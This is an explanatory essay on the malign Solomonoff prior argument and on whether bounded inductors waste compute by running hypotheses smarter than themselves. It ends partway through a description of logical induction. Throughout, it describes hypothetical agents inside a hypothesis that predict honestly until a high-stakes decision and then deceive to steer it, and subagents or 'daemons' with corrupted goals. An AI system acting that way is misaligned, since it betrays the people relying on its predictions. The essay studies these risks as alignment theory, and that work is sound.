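# Does a bounded reasoner waste resources by running hypotheses smarter than itself?

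## Inductive agents, their hypotheses and the worry about agents inside them

Induction is inference from what one has observed to what one has not. In formal theories, a procedure that makes such inferences, here called an inductor, usually keeps a large stock of hypotheses, which are programs or strategies. It checks each against the data so far and predicts in line with those that have done well. A hypothesis can contain an agent. For example, a program that describes a whole world may describe thinking beings in it, and they may think better than the inductor does. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that an inductor which finds and runs such a hypothesis is using its resources badly. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, replied that the inductor does not need to run anything, because it can infer what the other agent would do. Their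 dispute grew out of an older argument about Solomonoff induction, an idealised inductor.

### Solomonoff induction

*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* traces the problem of induction back to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient Greek sceptic, who observed that nobody can review all the cases that fall under a rule, and that reviewing only some leaves the rule open to refutation by the next case. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal gives a recipe for how much to believe in each way a sequence might continue, but it does not remove that doubt.

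In this recipe the data are a string of bits that arrive one at a time, and a hypothesis is a computer program that prints a string of bits. The programs run on some fixed universal machine, that is, a machine that can imitate any other computer when someone feeds it the right program. Before any data come in, a program that is *ℓ* bits long gets the weight 2^(−*ℓ*). One way to see where the number comes from is to imagine feeding the machine the results of fair coin tosses: 2^(−*ℓ*) is the chance that the first *ℓ* tosses spell out exactly that program. (The coding has to be such that no program is the opening stretch of a longer one, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.) These starting weights make up the Solomonoff prior, "prior" being the statistician's word for probabilities held before the data. The probability of a string *x* is then the total weight of all the programs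 whose output begins with *x*:

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*p*)), summed over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*.

To predict the next bit, the inductor takes M(*x*0) and M(*x*1), the totals for the two possible continuations, and scales them to add up to 1.

Mark Xu uses the string 0101 as an example in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). A toy version with three programs of invented lengths shows the arithmetic.

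| Program | Length | Starting weight | After the data 0101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: print 0 for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | gone |
| B: print 01 over and over | 5 bits | 1/32 | 8/9 of what remains |
| C: print 0101, then 1 for ever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1/9 of what remains |

At the start, program A holds 32/41 of the total weight, about 78%, because it is the shortest. The first bit, 0, fits all three programs, so the weights don't change. The second bit, 1, rules out A. Programs B and C both fit all four bits, so they keep their original ratio. B has 2³ = 8 times the weight of C because it is three bits shorter. The inductor therefore assigns probability 8/9 to the next bit being 0 and 1/9 to its being 1. If that bit is 0, C is ruled out too.

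This is ordinary Bayesian updating. A program that prints definite bits keeps its weight if it matches the observation and drops out if it doesn't. If a hypothesis instead gives probabilities for the next bit, the inductor multiplies its weight by the probability it gave to the bit that came. In both cases, a hypothesis can gain weight relative to its rivals only by predicting better than they do, and the relative weights of two hypotheses that have predicted equally well so far still depend only on their lengths. Program C is worth remembering because it matches the data perfectly up to a point and then diverges from it.

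The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can compute it exactly. Computing M(*x*) requires knowing which programs will ever print *x*. Some programs run for a long time before they print anything, others run forever and print nothing, and Turing proved that no general method can tell the two apart. An algorithm can run more and more programs for longer and add up the weights of those that have printed *x* so far. This total approaches M(*x*) from below, but the algorithm can't determine how much is still missing.

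*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Sven Neth, 2022) discusses this uncomputability alongside a second well-known problem, that the prior depends on the choice of universal machine. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another. The difference in length is bounded, because any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed interpreter, and priors built on different machines come to agree as data accumulate. But the interpreter may be long, and 20 extra bits cut a program's weight by a factor of about a million.

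The weight of a program depends only on its length, so a program of a few hundred bits keeps its full weight even if running it would take longer than any physical computer could last.

### Computable inductors and bounded agents

Solomonoff induction is an ideal, but the dispute between Christiano and Kosoy concerns reasoners that could exist. The logical inductor is a formal model closer to such reasoners. It is a computable procedure that assigns probabilities to logical statements, including mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It treats each probability as a price, so a statement with probability 0.7 costs 0.7 to buy and pays 1 if it turns out true. Trading strategies, called traders, buy and sell at these prices, and the inductor sets the prices so that no efficient trader can keep making money without limit while risking only a limited sum. Like a program in Solomonoff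 induction, each trader represents a view about how things will turn out, and traders that have grown rich have more influence on the prices.

Being computable is still a weak requirement, since a computable procedure may take longer than the age of the universe to run. A bounded agent has a fixed budget of computing steps and memory. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to formalising good reasoning for agents that are part of their environment, describes the constraint as one of size, because such an agent's models must fit inside the world they model. A Solomonoff inductor avoids this constraint only because it is outside every world it considers. Its hypotheses are computable programs and it is not computable, so none of them can contain a true copy of it. A bounded agent is inside its world, and both that world and the worlds its hypotheses describe can easily contain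 reasoners with larger budgets.

### The argument that the prior is malign

Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior is malign. Most later discussion relies on Xu's post, which adds worked examples and a round of objections. According to the argument, some of the shortest programs that fit our data do so because agents inside them, with aims of their own, are producing the predictions. Such a program is a malign hypothesis, meaning that it predicts well as long as that suits the agents but may mispredict when a false prediction would serve them.

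Xu first observes that the shortest program for a task may work in a strange way. He invents a programming language, python^10, in which the programmer must type each letter or digit outside quotation marks ten times in a row for it to count. Ordinary Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as code. So for nearly every task, the shortest python^10 program consists of exec, with each letter typed ten times, followed by ordinary Python in quotation marks. If python^10 had safety features that Python lacks, these programs would not have them, because the quoted code runs as ordinary Python.

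Suppose a Solomonoff inductor has to predict what a person will type. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole Earth, and a third simulates the whole universe from its beginning, and each then reads off what the person types. Since a program isn't penalized for running time, the third may well be shorter than the second, because the initial state of the universe is probably simpler to describe than the state of the Earth. However, the third program must also specify where in the universe the typing occurs, which takes many bits. A fourth program simulates a different universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours, and reads off their answer. If that universe has simpler laws than ours, the fourth program could be the shortest of all, much as exec is in python^10.

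Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules, takes very little code and produces very intricate patterns. Xu thinks beings with preferences would likely appear somewhere in universes like this, since evolution is itself a simple regularity, and that they would tend to extend their control over their surroundings over time. He calls them consequentialists. If they discover that the laws of their universe are simple, they can infer that some short program simulates them and that its output has weight in the Solomonoff prior.

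The simulated agents would need to control the place where the program reads its output. Xu gives an example in which humans are the simulated agents. The prior includes a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100 on, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 if there is not. Whoever moves the iron decides what that program predicts. The program is long, so it has almost no weight in the prior, but agents who wanted influence could look for places in their own universe that are simple to specify and write their predictions there. Their aim would be to sway a decision in another universe, such as ours, where an inductor might be about to use its predictions to decide something important. The agents could predict our data accurately until then, and give a false prediction when the decision depended on it.

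Xu argues that the malign hypothesis needs no extra bits for its change of course. Xu is responding to the objection that it resembles program C in the toy example, which needs extra bits to change course and so loses to the simpler program that keeps going. The malign program specifies only a universe and a place to read. The inhabitants themselves come up with the plan to predict well now and deceive later, so the plan adds nothing to the program's length.

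Another objection is that agents inside a hypothesis may not control the data that is simplest to read. In the Game of Life, the simplest way to read a cell starts at the first tick, long before any agents exist. Xu relays Christiano's reply that honest hypotheses have the same problem. A program that predicts what a person types must also start reading at a specific late moment, and a malign program only has to be compared with others that predict equally well. Xu also doubts that agents with opposed aims would cancel each other out, partly because weight falls so steeply with program length that one simple universe may dominate any given version of the prior. Even a hundred equally placed universes could share the influence by lottery, each acting with a 1% chance.

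The agents also have an advantage that Xu calls the anthropic update. A predictor has to spread probability over all the strings it might face. Agents who want influence can ignore most of those strings and consider only worlds where someone uses a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion meets that condition, and that perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough for the agents to try to influence. In program length, the first guess gives the agents an advantage of about 20 to 30 bits, and the second adds about 10.

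### How large the programs might be

Xu estimates how many bytes it takes to specify a universe with agents in it, and he presents the estimate as guesswork. Hobbyists competing to write the shortest code have produced versions of the Game of Life in 96, 39, 32 and even 6 bytes, depending on the language. He uses the smallest figure because agents can concentrate on the machines that suit them. He allows 8 bytes for the starting pattern, enough for an 8-by-8 square of cells. His reference points are a 10-cell pattern that grows forever and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a variant of the game. Neither comes near intelligent life, and this is the least certain number in the estimate. He adds 2 bytes for the rule for reading the output. The total is about 16 bytes, which he widens to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

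Xu compares this with the information in the data. By the time anyone uses the prior for an important decision, the observations imply that there are observers, that they have developed the Solomonoff prior, that they use it with one particular machine, and that this decision is among the few that matter. Xu estimates that all of this amounts to at least a megabyte, though he admits that the estimate may have the reasoning backwards. If he is right, any program that still fits the data is at least that long, and describing a universe with agents takes up at most a thousandth of it. The rest of the program can be used to narrow down which universe it is, and so to pick out agents who would care about this decision.

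A reviewer of the post thought the argument fails at this point. The reviewer wanted numerical estimates of how many universes full of such agents fit into programs below a given length, and of how many users of the prior there are for them to target, because a verbal argument can't settle either number.

Later writers have disagreed about what the argument depends on. David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that Solomonoff induction is not essential to it and that a more general argument can replace it. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, writes that he had long thought there was no real attack, because if an ideal inductor takes seriously that it may be in a simulation, so should we. He changed his mind "somewhat" after conversations with Kosoy and others at a conference.

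### The exchange between Christiano and Kosoy

The disagreement about resources arose in the comments on Xu's LessWrong post. Kosoy and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, both reviewed the post for the forum's annual review of posts from 2020. Kosoy thought the danger was more general than Xu had presented it, and threatened any sufficiently powerful AI whose hypotheses refer directly to its own observations and actions. Wentworth thought it was narrower, because Solomonoff induction is guaranteed, given enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any computable world. Malign agents should therefore lose their influence in the long run, except where the world itself contains or reacts to the inductor.

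Christiano replied to Wentworth that malign agents could behave well wherever feedback would expose them and defect only on important decisions that give no feedback. But he conceded that he did not expect the malignness of the prior to matter much in realistic cases, because the problem comes from "being so much weaker than agents inside of your prior", a situation one would want to avoid anyway. When Kosoy asked him to explain, Christiano said an inductor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is doing "a terrible job" with its resources, since it is supposed to be about as smart as those resources allow.

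Kosoy said this seemed wrong to her. She wrote that the inductor "doesn't literally simulate the attacker" but reasons about it and infers what the attacker would do, and she saw no waste in that.

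## The argument that running a smarter hypothesis is wasteful

Christiano's charge against an agent whose inductor finds and runs a much smarter hypothesis leaves one step of the reasoning unstated. With that step written in, it becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent tries to be as smart as it can with all of its resources.
2. The hypothesis runs on a part of those resources.
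3. The hypothesis is much smarter than the agent at the agent's own task.
4. The agent could have used the resources in the way the hypothesis uses them.
5. So the agent is using its resources badly.

Christiano states premises 1 and 3 almost explicitly. Premise 2 follows from the word "runs", since a program that the agent runs takes its steps and memory from the agent's budget. Kosoy rejects this premise. Premise 4 is unstated. Without it, the first three premises show only that somebody could have used the budget better, and the agent has done badly only if it could have done so itself. Jessica Taylor, restating Christiano's view in *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), found it odd that an agent could design better rockets by thinking about someone else thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

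The argument doesn't apply to Solomonoff induction. An ideal inductor has unlimited compute, so it has no need to avoid waste. Christiano can therefore consistently hold that the Solomonoff prior is malign and that this matters little for reasoners that could exist. He made a similar distinction in *Open question* (2018), where he attributed the problem with Solomonoff induction to "too much compute".

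### What "smarter" and "waste" mean

Here, a hypothesis is smarter than the agent if it performs the agent's own task as accurately in fewer computing steps, or more accurately in the same number. For an inductor, that task is predicting what it will observe next. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, relies on nearly this meaning, pointing out that there are almost always many algorithms for the same problem, with very different levels of efficiency, and that predicting the next bit is no exception.

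Accuracy has to be measured on new questions. A program that stores a table of answers to last year's questions can reply in a few steps, but only because the computation was done when the table was made, and the program is useless for any question not in the table.

Skill at other things doesn't count towards premise 3 either, though it may add to the danger. The same commenter imagines being one of ten experts recruited to advise a government. The expert can gain influence by guessing which signals the government uses to decide whom to trust, and by exploiting the other nine experts' weaknesses. To do this, the expert doesn't need to build copies of the government and the other experts, and doesn't obviously need to know more about the subject than the government could find out for itself. The commenter thinks a malign hypothesis must run a more efficient algorithm than the inductor around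 it. But a hypothesis gains weight by predicting better than the other hypotheses, and it can do that without being *much* smarter than the agent as a whole. Christiano's argument applies when that gap is large, so it doesn't cover a malign hypothesis that is only a little better than its rivals.

The argument is much easier to defend if "waste" means waste in hindsight than if it means avoidable waste. An agent wastes resources in hindsight if another use of the same budget would have served its task better. The waste is avoidable if the agent also knew of that other use, or could have found out about it using fewer resources than it would have saved. For example, someone who searches several rooms for lost keys has wasted time in hindsight, because they could have gone straight to the right room. The waste was avoidable only if they knew which room that was or could have found out quickly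 enough to save time.

*Open question* describes how a computation could be wasteful even if its user had no practical way to remove the waste. It concerns Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates, and the number of gates measures how much work a circuit does. Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit that predicts a person's behaviour to a given accuracy could be a "daemon", his term for an agent with its own aims that a search produces. He suspected that it could not. If a daemon uses complex reasoning to answer "Should I predict well?", one could replace all of that reasoning with the answer "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and could never decide to stop predicting well. If this is right, every daemon wastes gates in hindsight. But Christiano also noted that cryptography might obfuscate the daemon, in which case no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller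 circuit.

His suspicion about minimal circuits may also be wrong. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, has argued that even a very fast program might contain something malign. One fast way to solve a classification problem is to search for a neural network that solves it and then use that network. Requiring the search to find a *fast* network could make the search take longer, so the fastest procedure overall might use a network that does some unnecessary work, and that work could serve other aims. The computation a hypothesis requires includes the computation used to find it, and this determines whether the agent in Christiano's argument has done anything wrong.

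### A thousand hypotheses on one budget

Suppose an agent can spend 10^12 steps on each question and divides them equally among 1,000 hypotheses, so that each gets 10^9. One hypothesis, H, answers the question within its 10^9 steps, and the other 999 fail. The agent's own method, which uses no hypotheses, would need 10^13 steps, ten times the whole budget.

Premise 2 holds, since H runs on a thousandth of the agent's steps. Premise 3 holds if H is compared with the agent's own method, because H is 10,000 times as efficient. Running H alone would have answered the question and left enough steps for 999 more of the same size, so in hindsight the agent wasted 99.9% of its budget.

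But the agent did not know beforehand which hypothesis was H, and its own method could not have finished. Running one hypothesis at random would have worked one time in a thousand. Running all of them was certain to produce the answer, in a tenth of the steps its own method would have needed. If correct answers are easy to recognise, as they are when factoring a large number, the agent can try the hypotheses one at a time and stop at the first success. That takes about 500 tries on average, or 5 × 10^11 steps. This seems like a good use of computation. Running the hypotheses that failed was part of finding H, and premise 4 is false of an agent that has not found it yet.

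The calculation is very different once the agent has found H. The table shows the resources used on 100 such questions, assuming that H can answer all of them and that one success is enough to identify it.

| What the agent does | First question | Next 99 questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses its own method (if it had the budget) | 10^13 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Runs all 1,000 hypotheses every time | 10^12 | 9.9 × 10^13 | 10^14 |
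| Runs all 1,000 once, then only H | 10^12 | 9.9 × 10^10 | about 1.1 × 10^12 |
| Runs only H from the start | 10^9 | 9.9 × 10^10 | 10^11 |

An agent that starts in ignorance can't count on achieving the total in the last row, but it can achieve the total in the row above. If it keeps running all 1,000 hypotheses instead, it uses about 90 times the resources to get the same answers. Christiano's charge of waste is correct in this case because the agent could avoid the extra use.

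One success may not be enough, of course. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers which the agent learns only later, and the 999 other hypotheses are guessing at random. After one question about 500 of them are still level with H. After ten questions about one is, so an agent that stopped there might easily put its trust in a lucky guesser. After twenty, the chance that any guesser is still level with H is roughly one in a thousand. This sounds expensive, but if the agent drops every hypothesis at its first mistake, about half of the remaining guessers go each time, and all twenty rounds together cost only about 2 × 10^12 steps. The agent pays for roughly two full rounds. (Dropping a hypothesis at its first mistake is safe only because H never makes one. Bounded inductors that have to tolerate mistakes pay more.)

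Nostalgebraist makes a similar point about dropping the rest, but uses it to doubt that one element of a search could reason about the entire search well enough to steer it. If an element could do that, the search would in a sense be unnecessary, because we could delete all the other elements and consult only that one. The commenter with the ten experts agrees that an inductor that used its computing power optimally would have no trouble with malign hypotheses, because none of them could predict better than the alternatives. But the algorithms people build are usually not optimal, and the commenter expects some of them to find more efficient algorithms inside themselves.

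The comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* give some idea of what H might be in practice. One participant proposes a version of Solomonoff induction that considers only programs below a fixed length and running time. Another replies that a time limit will usually rule out our own universe as a hypothesis, because it takes so much computation to run, and that the inductor will instead find something more compact, plausibly a better and more efficient induction algorithm. The first participant doubts this, arguing that a general inductor running some program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The second answers that describing even a moderately complex world may take more bits than describing an inductor that can learn about it. Neither proves the point, but if the second is right, H need not contain a civilisation, and premises 2 and 3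 can both hold with an ordinary amount of computation.

### Whether the agent is already as smart as its best part

It is strange to say that H is smarter than the agent, because H is part of the agent. Once the agent has learnt to rely on H, it gives H's answers, so its answers are exactly as accurate as H's. "Much smarter than you" therefore can't mean that H gives better answers than the agent does.

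Premise 3 could mean that H is better than the agent's own method. In the example H is better by a factor of 10,000, but the agent isn't using its own method. It weighs hypotheses only because some of them may do better than it could unaided. Similarly, a person doesn't misuse a pocket calculator by letting it do long division faster than they could. On this reading premise 3 is easy to satisfy, and the conclusion depends almost entirely on premise 4.

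It could also mean that H does the same work in fewer steps than the whole agent, including its hypotheses. The agent takes 10^12 steps to produce what H produces in 10^9, so H is 1,000 times as efficient. In general, if a hypothesis gets a fraction *s* of the agent's steps and the agent follows its predictions, the hypothesis is about 1/*s* times as efficient as the agent. A hypothesis with half the steps is twice as efficient, and if H has all of them, the ratio is 1 and premise 3 is false. The ratio can stay large only if the agent keeps spreading its steps thinly after it has learnt where to concentrate them. On this reading the argument is sound, but it comes close to assuming its conclusion, since premise 3 already amounts to a criticism of how the agent divides its steps.

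Neither reading explains why a malign hypothesis is worrying. The agent matches H only on the questions it asks H, and only as long as H's answers are honest. Suppose agents inside H can tell when an important decision depends on their prediction, and give a false one. They then know the right answer to that question and the agent doesn't, even though the agent ran the computation that produced it. Cutting the waste doesn't help. An agent that drops the other 999 hypotheses uses its steps well by the table's standard, but it then has only H to rely on.

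### Deleting the malign hypotheses

Christiano told Kosoy that an agent would be even less capable if it kept the inductor but removed whatever is malign in it. In the example, deleting H doesn't fix the poor use of resources that Christiano complained of, and it removes the one component that made up for it. The agent is left with 999 hypotheses that fail and a method of its own that needs more resources than it has, so it no longer answers the question.

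He calls the problem worse "from the competitiveness perspective". By competitiveness he means whether a system built to be safe can keep up with systems built with less care. A rival who leaves H in place can answer in 10^9 steps a question that would take the cautious agent 10^13, and the rival may not know or care that H has aims of its own.

How much extra computation the agent needs if it deletes H depends on the next-best hypothesis. If another of the 1,000 could answer the question in 10^11 steps, the agent could do without H by giving that hypothesis a hundred times its present allowance, which is a tenth of the total budget. If an honest hypothesis needed only 2 × 10^9 steps, the agent would need very little extra computation, but H would then not be much smarter than the agent's other hypotheses. Christiano's argument is about cases where H is much smarter than the others, and those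 are the cases where replacing it takes a lot of computation.

The agent would also have to know which hypotheses to delete. A malign hypothesis predicts as well as an honest one until the decisive moment, so the agent can't identify it from its past predictions. The agent could instead delete every hypothesis that seems to contain a reasoner, but that would remove honest reasoners too, and the agent would lose still more.

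Deletion may still be the right choice, because an agent that can answer fewer questions may well be better than one that gives a disastrous answer to an important one. The argument leaves this out because, under premise 1, the agent only tries to be smart. In *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti daemon immune system* (2017), Taylor writes that it might be worth giving up maximal efficiency for better protection, but adds that someone would then have to explain why the protection doesn't cripple the agent.

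### Avoiding the gap

Christiano concludes that a reasoner should avoid being so much weaker than the agents in its prior. If the reasoner's own thinking were about as good as anything its search could find, no hypothesis would have much of an advantage to exploit, and the reasoner would lose little by removing a suspicious one.

Elsewhere he traces the gap to the prior. Weighing programs by length is a crude way to assign probabilities, and an intelligent agent can improve on it before seeing any data. For instance, people don't take seriously every program that could produce their experiences. They focus on hypotheses that explain their own existence and on which their choices matter, which excludes most programs and leaves more probability for the real world. An inductor with a crude prior may therefore do best by finding an agent with a better one and predicting through it. Christiano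 proposes giving the system the better prior from the start. He accepts that a system with limited computing power, such as a neural network, will never use an ideal prior. But he thinks this limit doesn't justify starting the network with a prior that is predictably worse than one it can learn.

This is the best support Christiano gives for premise 4, and it has the same weakness as the hindsight meaning of waste. If a search found a better method, the method was within the search's reach, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have written it down beforehand. Christiano says only that finding the right prior looks plausible enough to be worth working on.

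It also doesn't follow that large gaps will be rare. The standard example of a daemon, repeated in LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, is the human species. Natural selection optimises for reproductive fitness, but it produced people, who pursue goals that no longer track fitness reliably. This slow, blind search produced something far better than itself at solving problems, even though by Christiano's standard it made terrible use of a planet's resources for billions of years. Premise 1 is false of natural selection, which isn't trying to be smart. *Open question* names human evolution as a realistic learning procedure in which Christiano suspects daemons are a problem, so he would presumably accept the example. His claim that malign priors are unlikely to matter in realistic cases then depends on people noticing the inefficiency and fixing it.

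Taylor doubts that fixing it would be enough. She had argued earlier in February 2017 that daemons shouldn't trouble an idealised agent, but less than two weeks later she concluded that this was probably not true in general. Her rough model is a tree, with the agent's main goal at the top, subagents with subgoals below it, and further subagents below those. Each level adds another chance for a goal to become corrupted. A maximally efficient agent would therefore use some of its resources to guard against its own parts, much as an animal's body uses some to suppress cancer. Whales get cancer, but a rival creature that lived as whales do would have no advantage over them, because it would need the same defences.

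The defences could use a lot of resources. Taylor imagines a world that puts 10% more resources into security against its nations, while each nation does the same against its cities, each city against its inhabitants, and so on down to the parts of cells. If the increases compound, eight levels multiply the total by about 2.1 (1.1^8), and twenty-five levels by almost 11. She isn't sure how realistic this is. A commenter doubts that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons, and observes that low-level systems of the human brain, such as the visual system, never seem to try to take over.

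The subagents in Taylor's tree don't have to be smarter than the agent that contains them. A subagent with a corrupted goal can do harm even if it is no better than the whole agent at the agent's task. An agent could therefore fully meet Christiano's standard, with no hypothesis much smarter than itself and no computing steps to spare, and still have to spend resources guarding against its subagents.

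## What bounded inductors spend on their hypotheses, and what they get for it

Christiano's argument assumes that the hypothesis runs on part of the agent's resources and that it is much smarter than the agent. Both claims can be checked against actual algorithms. Computer scientists have designed several inductors and search procedures that keep many hypotheses because nobody can tell beforehand which will do well. Keeping them adds few prediction errors but usually takes an enormous amount of computing time.

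### The cost in errors

Log loss is a standard measure of prediction error. A predictor that gave probability *p* to the actual outcome loses log₂(1/*p*) bits. The loss is 0 bits if *p* was 1, 1 bit if *p* was 1/2, and about 10 bits if *p* was 1/1000.

Suppose an inductor gives its hypotheses starting weights that add up to at most 1 and predicts with the weighted mixture. The probability P(*x*) that it gives to a whole string of data *x* is then the sum of each hypothesis's probability for *x* times that hypothesis's weight. Pick any one hypothesis H, with weight *w*. None of the other terms in the sum is negative, so

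P(*x*) ≥ *w* · H(*x*).

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the bits before it, so the log losses on the bits add up to the log loss on the string. Taking logarithms therefore gives

total loss of the inductor ≤ total loss of H + log₂(1/*w*).

The derivation requires no assumptions about where the data come from, and the last term doesn't grow as data accumulate. A 20-bit program in the Solomonoff prior has weight 2^(−20), so the inductor loses at most 20 bits more than that program in total. Over a million predictions, this averages at most 0.00002 bits each. H may predict far better than the inductor at the start, but it can't keep doing so, because the inductor shifts weight towards H as H succeeds.

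If a hypothesis is still much smarter than the inductor after a lot of data, its advantage must be something other than accuracy on the predictions made so far. It may reach the same predictions in fewer steps, be better at something else, such as planning, or correctly answer questions that the data haven't yet tested.

### The cost in time

The same weights have a very different effect when they divide up computing time. Leonid Levin published the standard method in 1973, as Chedid recounts in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017). It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. For example, finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can check 83 × 97 by multiplying. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives a program of *ℓ* bits the fraction 2^(−*ℓ*) of the time, and stops when some program produces an answer that passes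 the check. If that program needs *t* steps, including checking, the whole search needs at most 2^*ℓ* · *t* steps.

| Length of the successful program | Most it can add to the log loss of a mixture | Most it can slow down a Levin search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 10 bits | 1,024 times |
| 20 bits | 20 bits | about a million times |
| 40 bits | 40 bits | about 10^12 times |
| 100 bits | 100 bits | about 10^30 times |

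The mixture's penalty is only the logarithm of the search's. Each observation is used to reweight the mixture's hypotheses, whereas a search on a single problem has no earlier successes to guide it.

Premises 2 and 3 are both true of Levin search. A successful 20-bit program uses a millionth of the search's steps, so it is a million times as efficient as the whole search. But the other steps are wasted only in hindsight, because there is no way to tell which program will succeed until one does.

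*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a search that benefits from running something smarter than itself. A simple scheme numbers all programs and gives half of its steps to the first, a quarter to the second, and so on. The thousandth program may then take 2^1000 times as long as it would alone. A better scheme, which shares time by program length, reduces this factor to at most a constant times the square of the program's number, which for the thousandth program is a million. Hutter points out that the better scheme is itself a program on the simple scheme's list. The simple scheme therefore runs it at regular intervals and is slower than it by at most a fixed factor. He still recommends using the better scheme directly, because that factor is rather large. Christiano gives the same advice, which is easy to follow here because the better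 method is already known.

### Cutting induction off

The most direct way to make Solomonoff induction computable is to consider only programs of at most *N* bits and stop each after *T* steps. A commenter on Wyeth's 2025 post about the malign prior proposed a version that gives equal weight to every program of a fixed length *N*. Shorter programs still get more weight if the machine ignores whatever follows the end of a program. A program of *ℓ* bits then begins 2^(*N*−*ℓ*) of the 2^*N* possible strings, so its total weight is 2^(−*ℓ*), as in the original prior. The mixture bound still holds, but only for programs within both limits.

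A prediction can take 2^*N* · *T* steps, the same order of computing time that Hutter gives for a time- and length-bounded agent. With *N* = 40 bits (the length of five typed characters) and *T* = 10^9, a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about 18 minutes per predicted bit. With *N* = 100 and the same *T*, it needs about 40 trillion years.

Manfred (2015), in *Limited agents need approximate induction*, imagines running such a predictor on the largest supercomputer of the day and giving it 50 years of stock prices. It runs out of time before it finds any useful program, because programs that reproduce the data exactly are extremely rare. Adding a list of errors to a program that gets 99% of the data right would make it exact, but also longer. In 10,000 bits of data, the program would make 100 errors, and locating each one takes about 13 bits, so the list adds about 1,300 bits.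 This is much shorter than the data but far too long for a search through all programs to reach. Manfred concludes that limited agents need to learn approximate models from experience and ignore some of the data, as people do when they smooth a curve.

Cut-off induction actually runs its hypotheses, giving each a tiny share of the steps. Any hypothesis that predicts well is therefore far more efficient than the inductor while the inductor keeps running all the others.

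### Charging for running time

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior, which gives a program less weight the longer it is and the longer it takes to run. Filan, Hutter and Leike analyse it alongside their own variant in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016). In their variant, a program of *ℓ* bits that takes *t* steps to print the data has weight 2^(−*ℓ*)/*t*, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit does.

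This penalty would count against the simulated universes in Xu's argument. A program that runs a universe for 10^100 steps before it prints the data would be penalized by the equivalent of 332 bits, more than twice the 128 bits (16 bytes) that Xu allows for describing a universe with agents in it. But a compact reasoner that works on the data directly would avoid most of the penalty, and it might also have aims of its own.

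In the mixture bound, the term log₂(1/*w*), which limits the inductor's extra loss, becomes *ℓ* + log₂ *t*. This grows slowly as the program takes more steps to print more data. If a 20-bit program takes *n*² steps to print *n* bits, the extra loss over a million bits is at most about 60 bits, compared with at most 20 for Solomonoff induction. Filan and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers random data whose probabilities are easy to estimate. When the data follow a fixed rule that a program can compute in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*), their predictor makes at most a logarithmic number of errors.

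A prior that favours fast programs can still take a long time to compute. Schmidhuber's version can be computed in exponential time and the variant in doubly exponential time, and Filan and colleagues prove that polynomial time isn't enough for either. If the data can themselves be computed in polynomial time, Schmidhuber's version can be computed in polynomial time and the variant in exponential time. So on easy data a program may need *n*² steps while the known method of computing the variant needs exponentially many in *n*. This gap grows as the data accumulate, even though the inductor makes fewer errors.

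### Running only one program for long

The algorithm that gives Hutter's paper its title avoids most of this cost, but it needs a formal specification of the problem. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs. When it finds a proof that some program gives the specified answer on every input and always finishes within some time bound, it puts the program on a list. Another 10% goes on working out how long the time bounds are for the input at hand. The remaining 80% goes to running the listed program with the best bound found so far. If *t* is the time bound of any such program, the total is at most

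5*t* + *d* · (time to compute *t*) + *c*,

where *d* and *c* don't depend on the input.

So on large enough inputs, the program doing the work is only about five times as efficient as the algorithm that found it, and premise 3 is false. But the constant *c* roughly doubles with every extra bit in the proof, and for a proof of 1,000 bits it exceeds 10^300 steps. On any input anyone will ever encounter, a program with a proof that long would be far more efficient than the search for it.

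A malign program can't use the list to give false answers, because it needs a proof that its answers are right on every input. Ordinary prediction lacks this protection, since nobody can formally specify tomorrow's observations. One could instead specify a bounded inductor and ask for a faster way to compute its predictions, but the algorithm would reproduce those predictions exactly, including any that agents inside a hypothesis had falsified.

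### The logical inductor's market

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines a logical inductor by the logical induction criterion, which requires that no trader computable in polynomial time exploit its prices. Each day, a theorem prover may add to a list of proved statements. A world is any way of making statements true or false that is consistent with the list so far, and a trader's holdings may be worth different amounts in different worlds. The trader exploits the prices if the possible values of its holdings never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit over time.

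Their construction works as follows on day *n*:

1. It runs the first *n* traders from a list that contains every polynomial-time trader. Each has a time limit, and a trader that exceeds it makes no trade that day.
2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trades that could lose more than the copy's budget.
3. It adds all the trades together, giving the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* the weight 2^(−*k*−*b*).
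4. It searches for prices at which the combined trades gain at most 2^(−*n*) dollars in any world.

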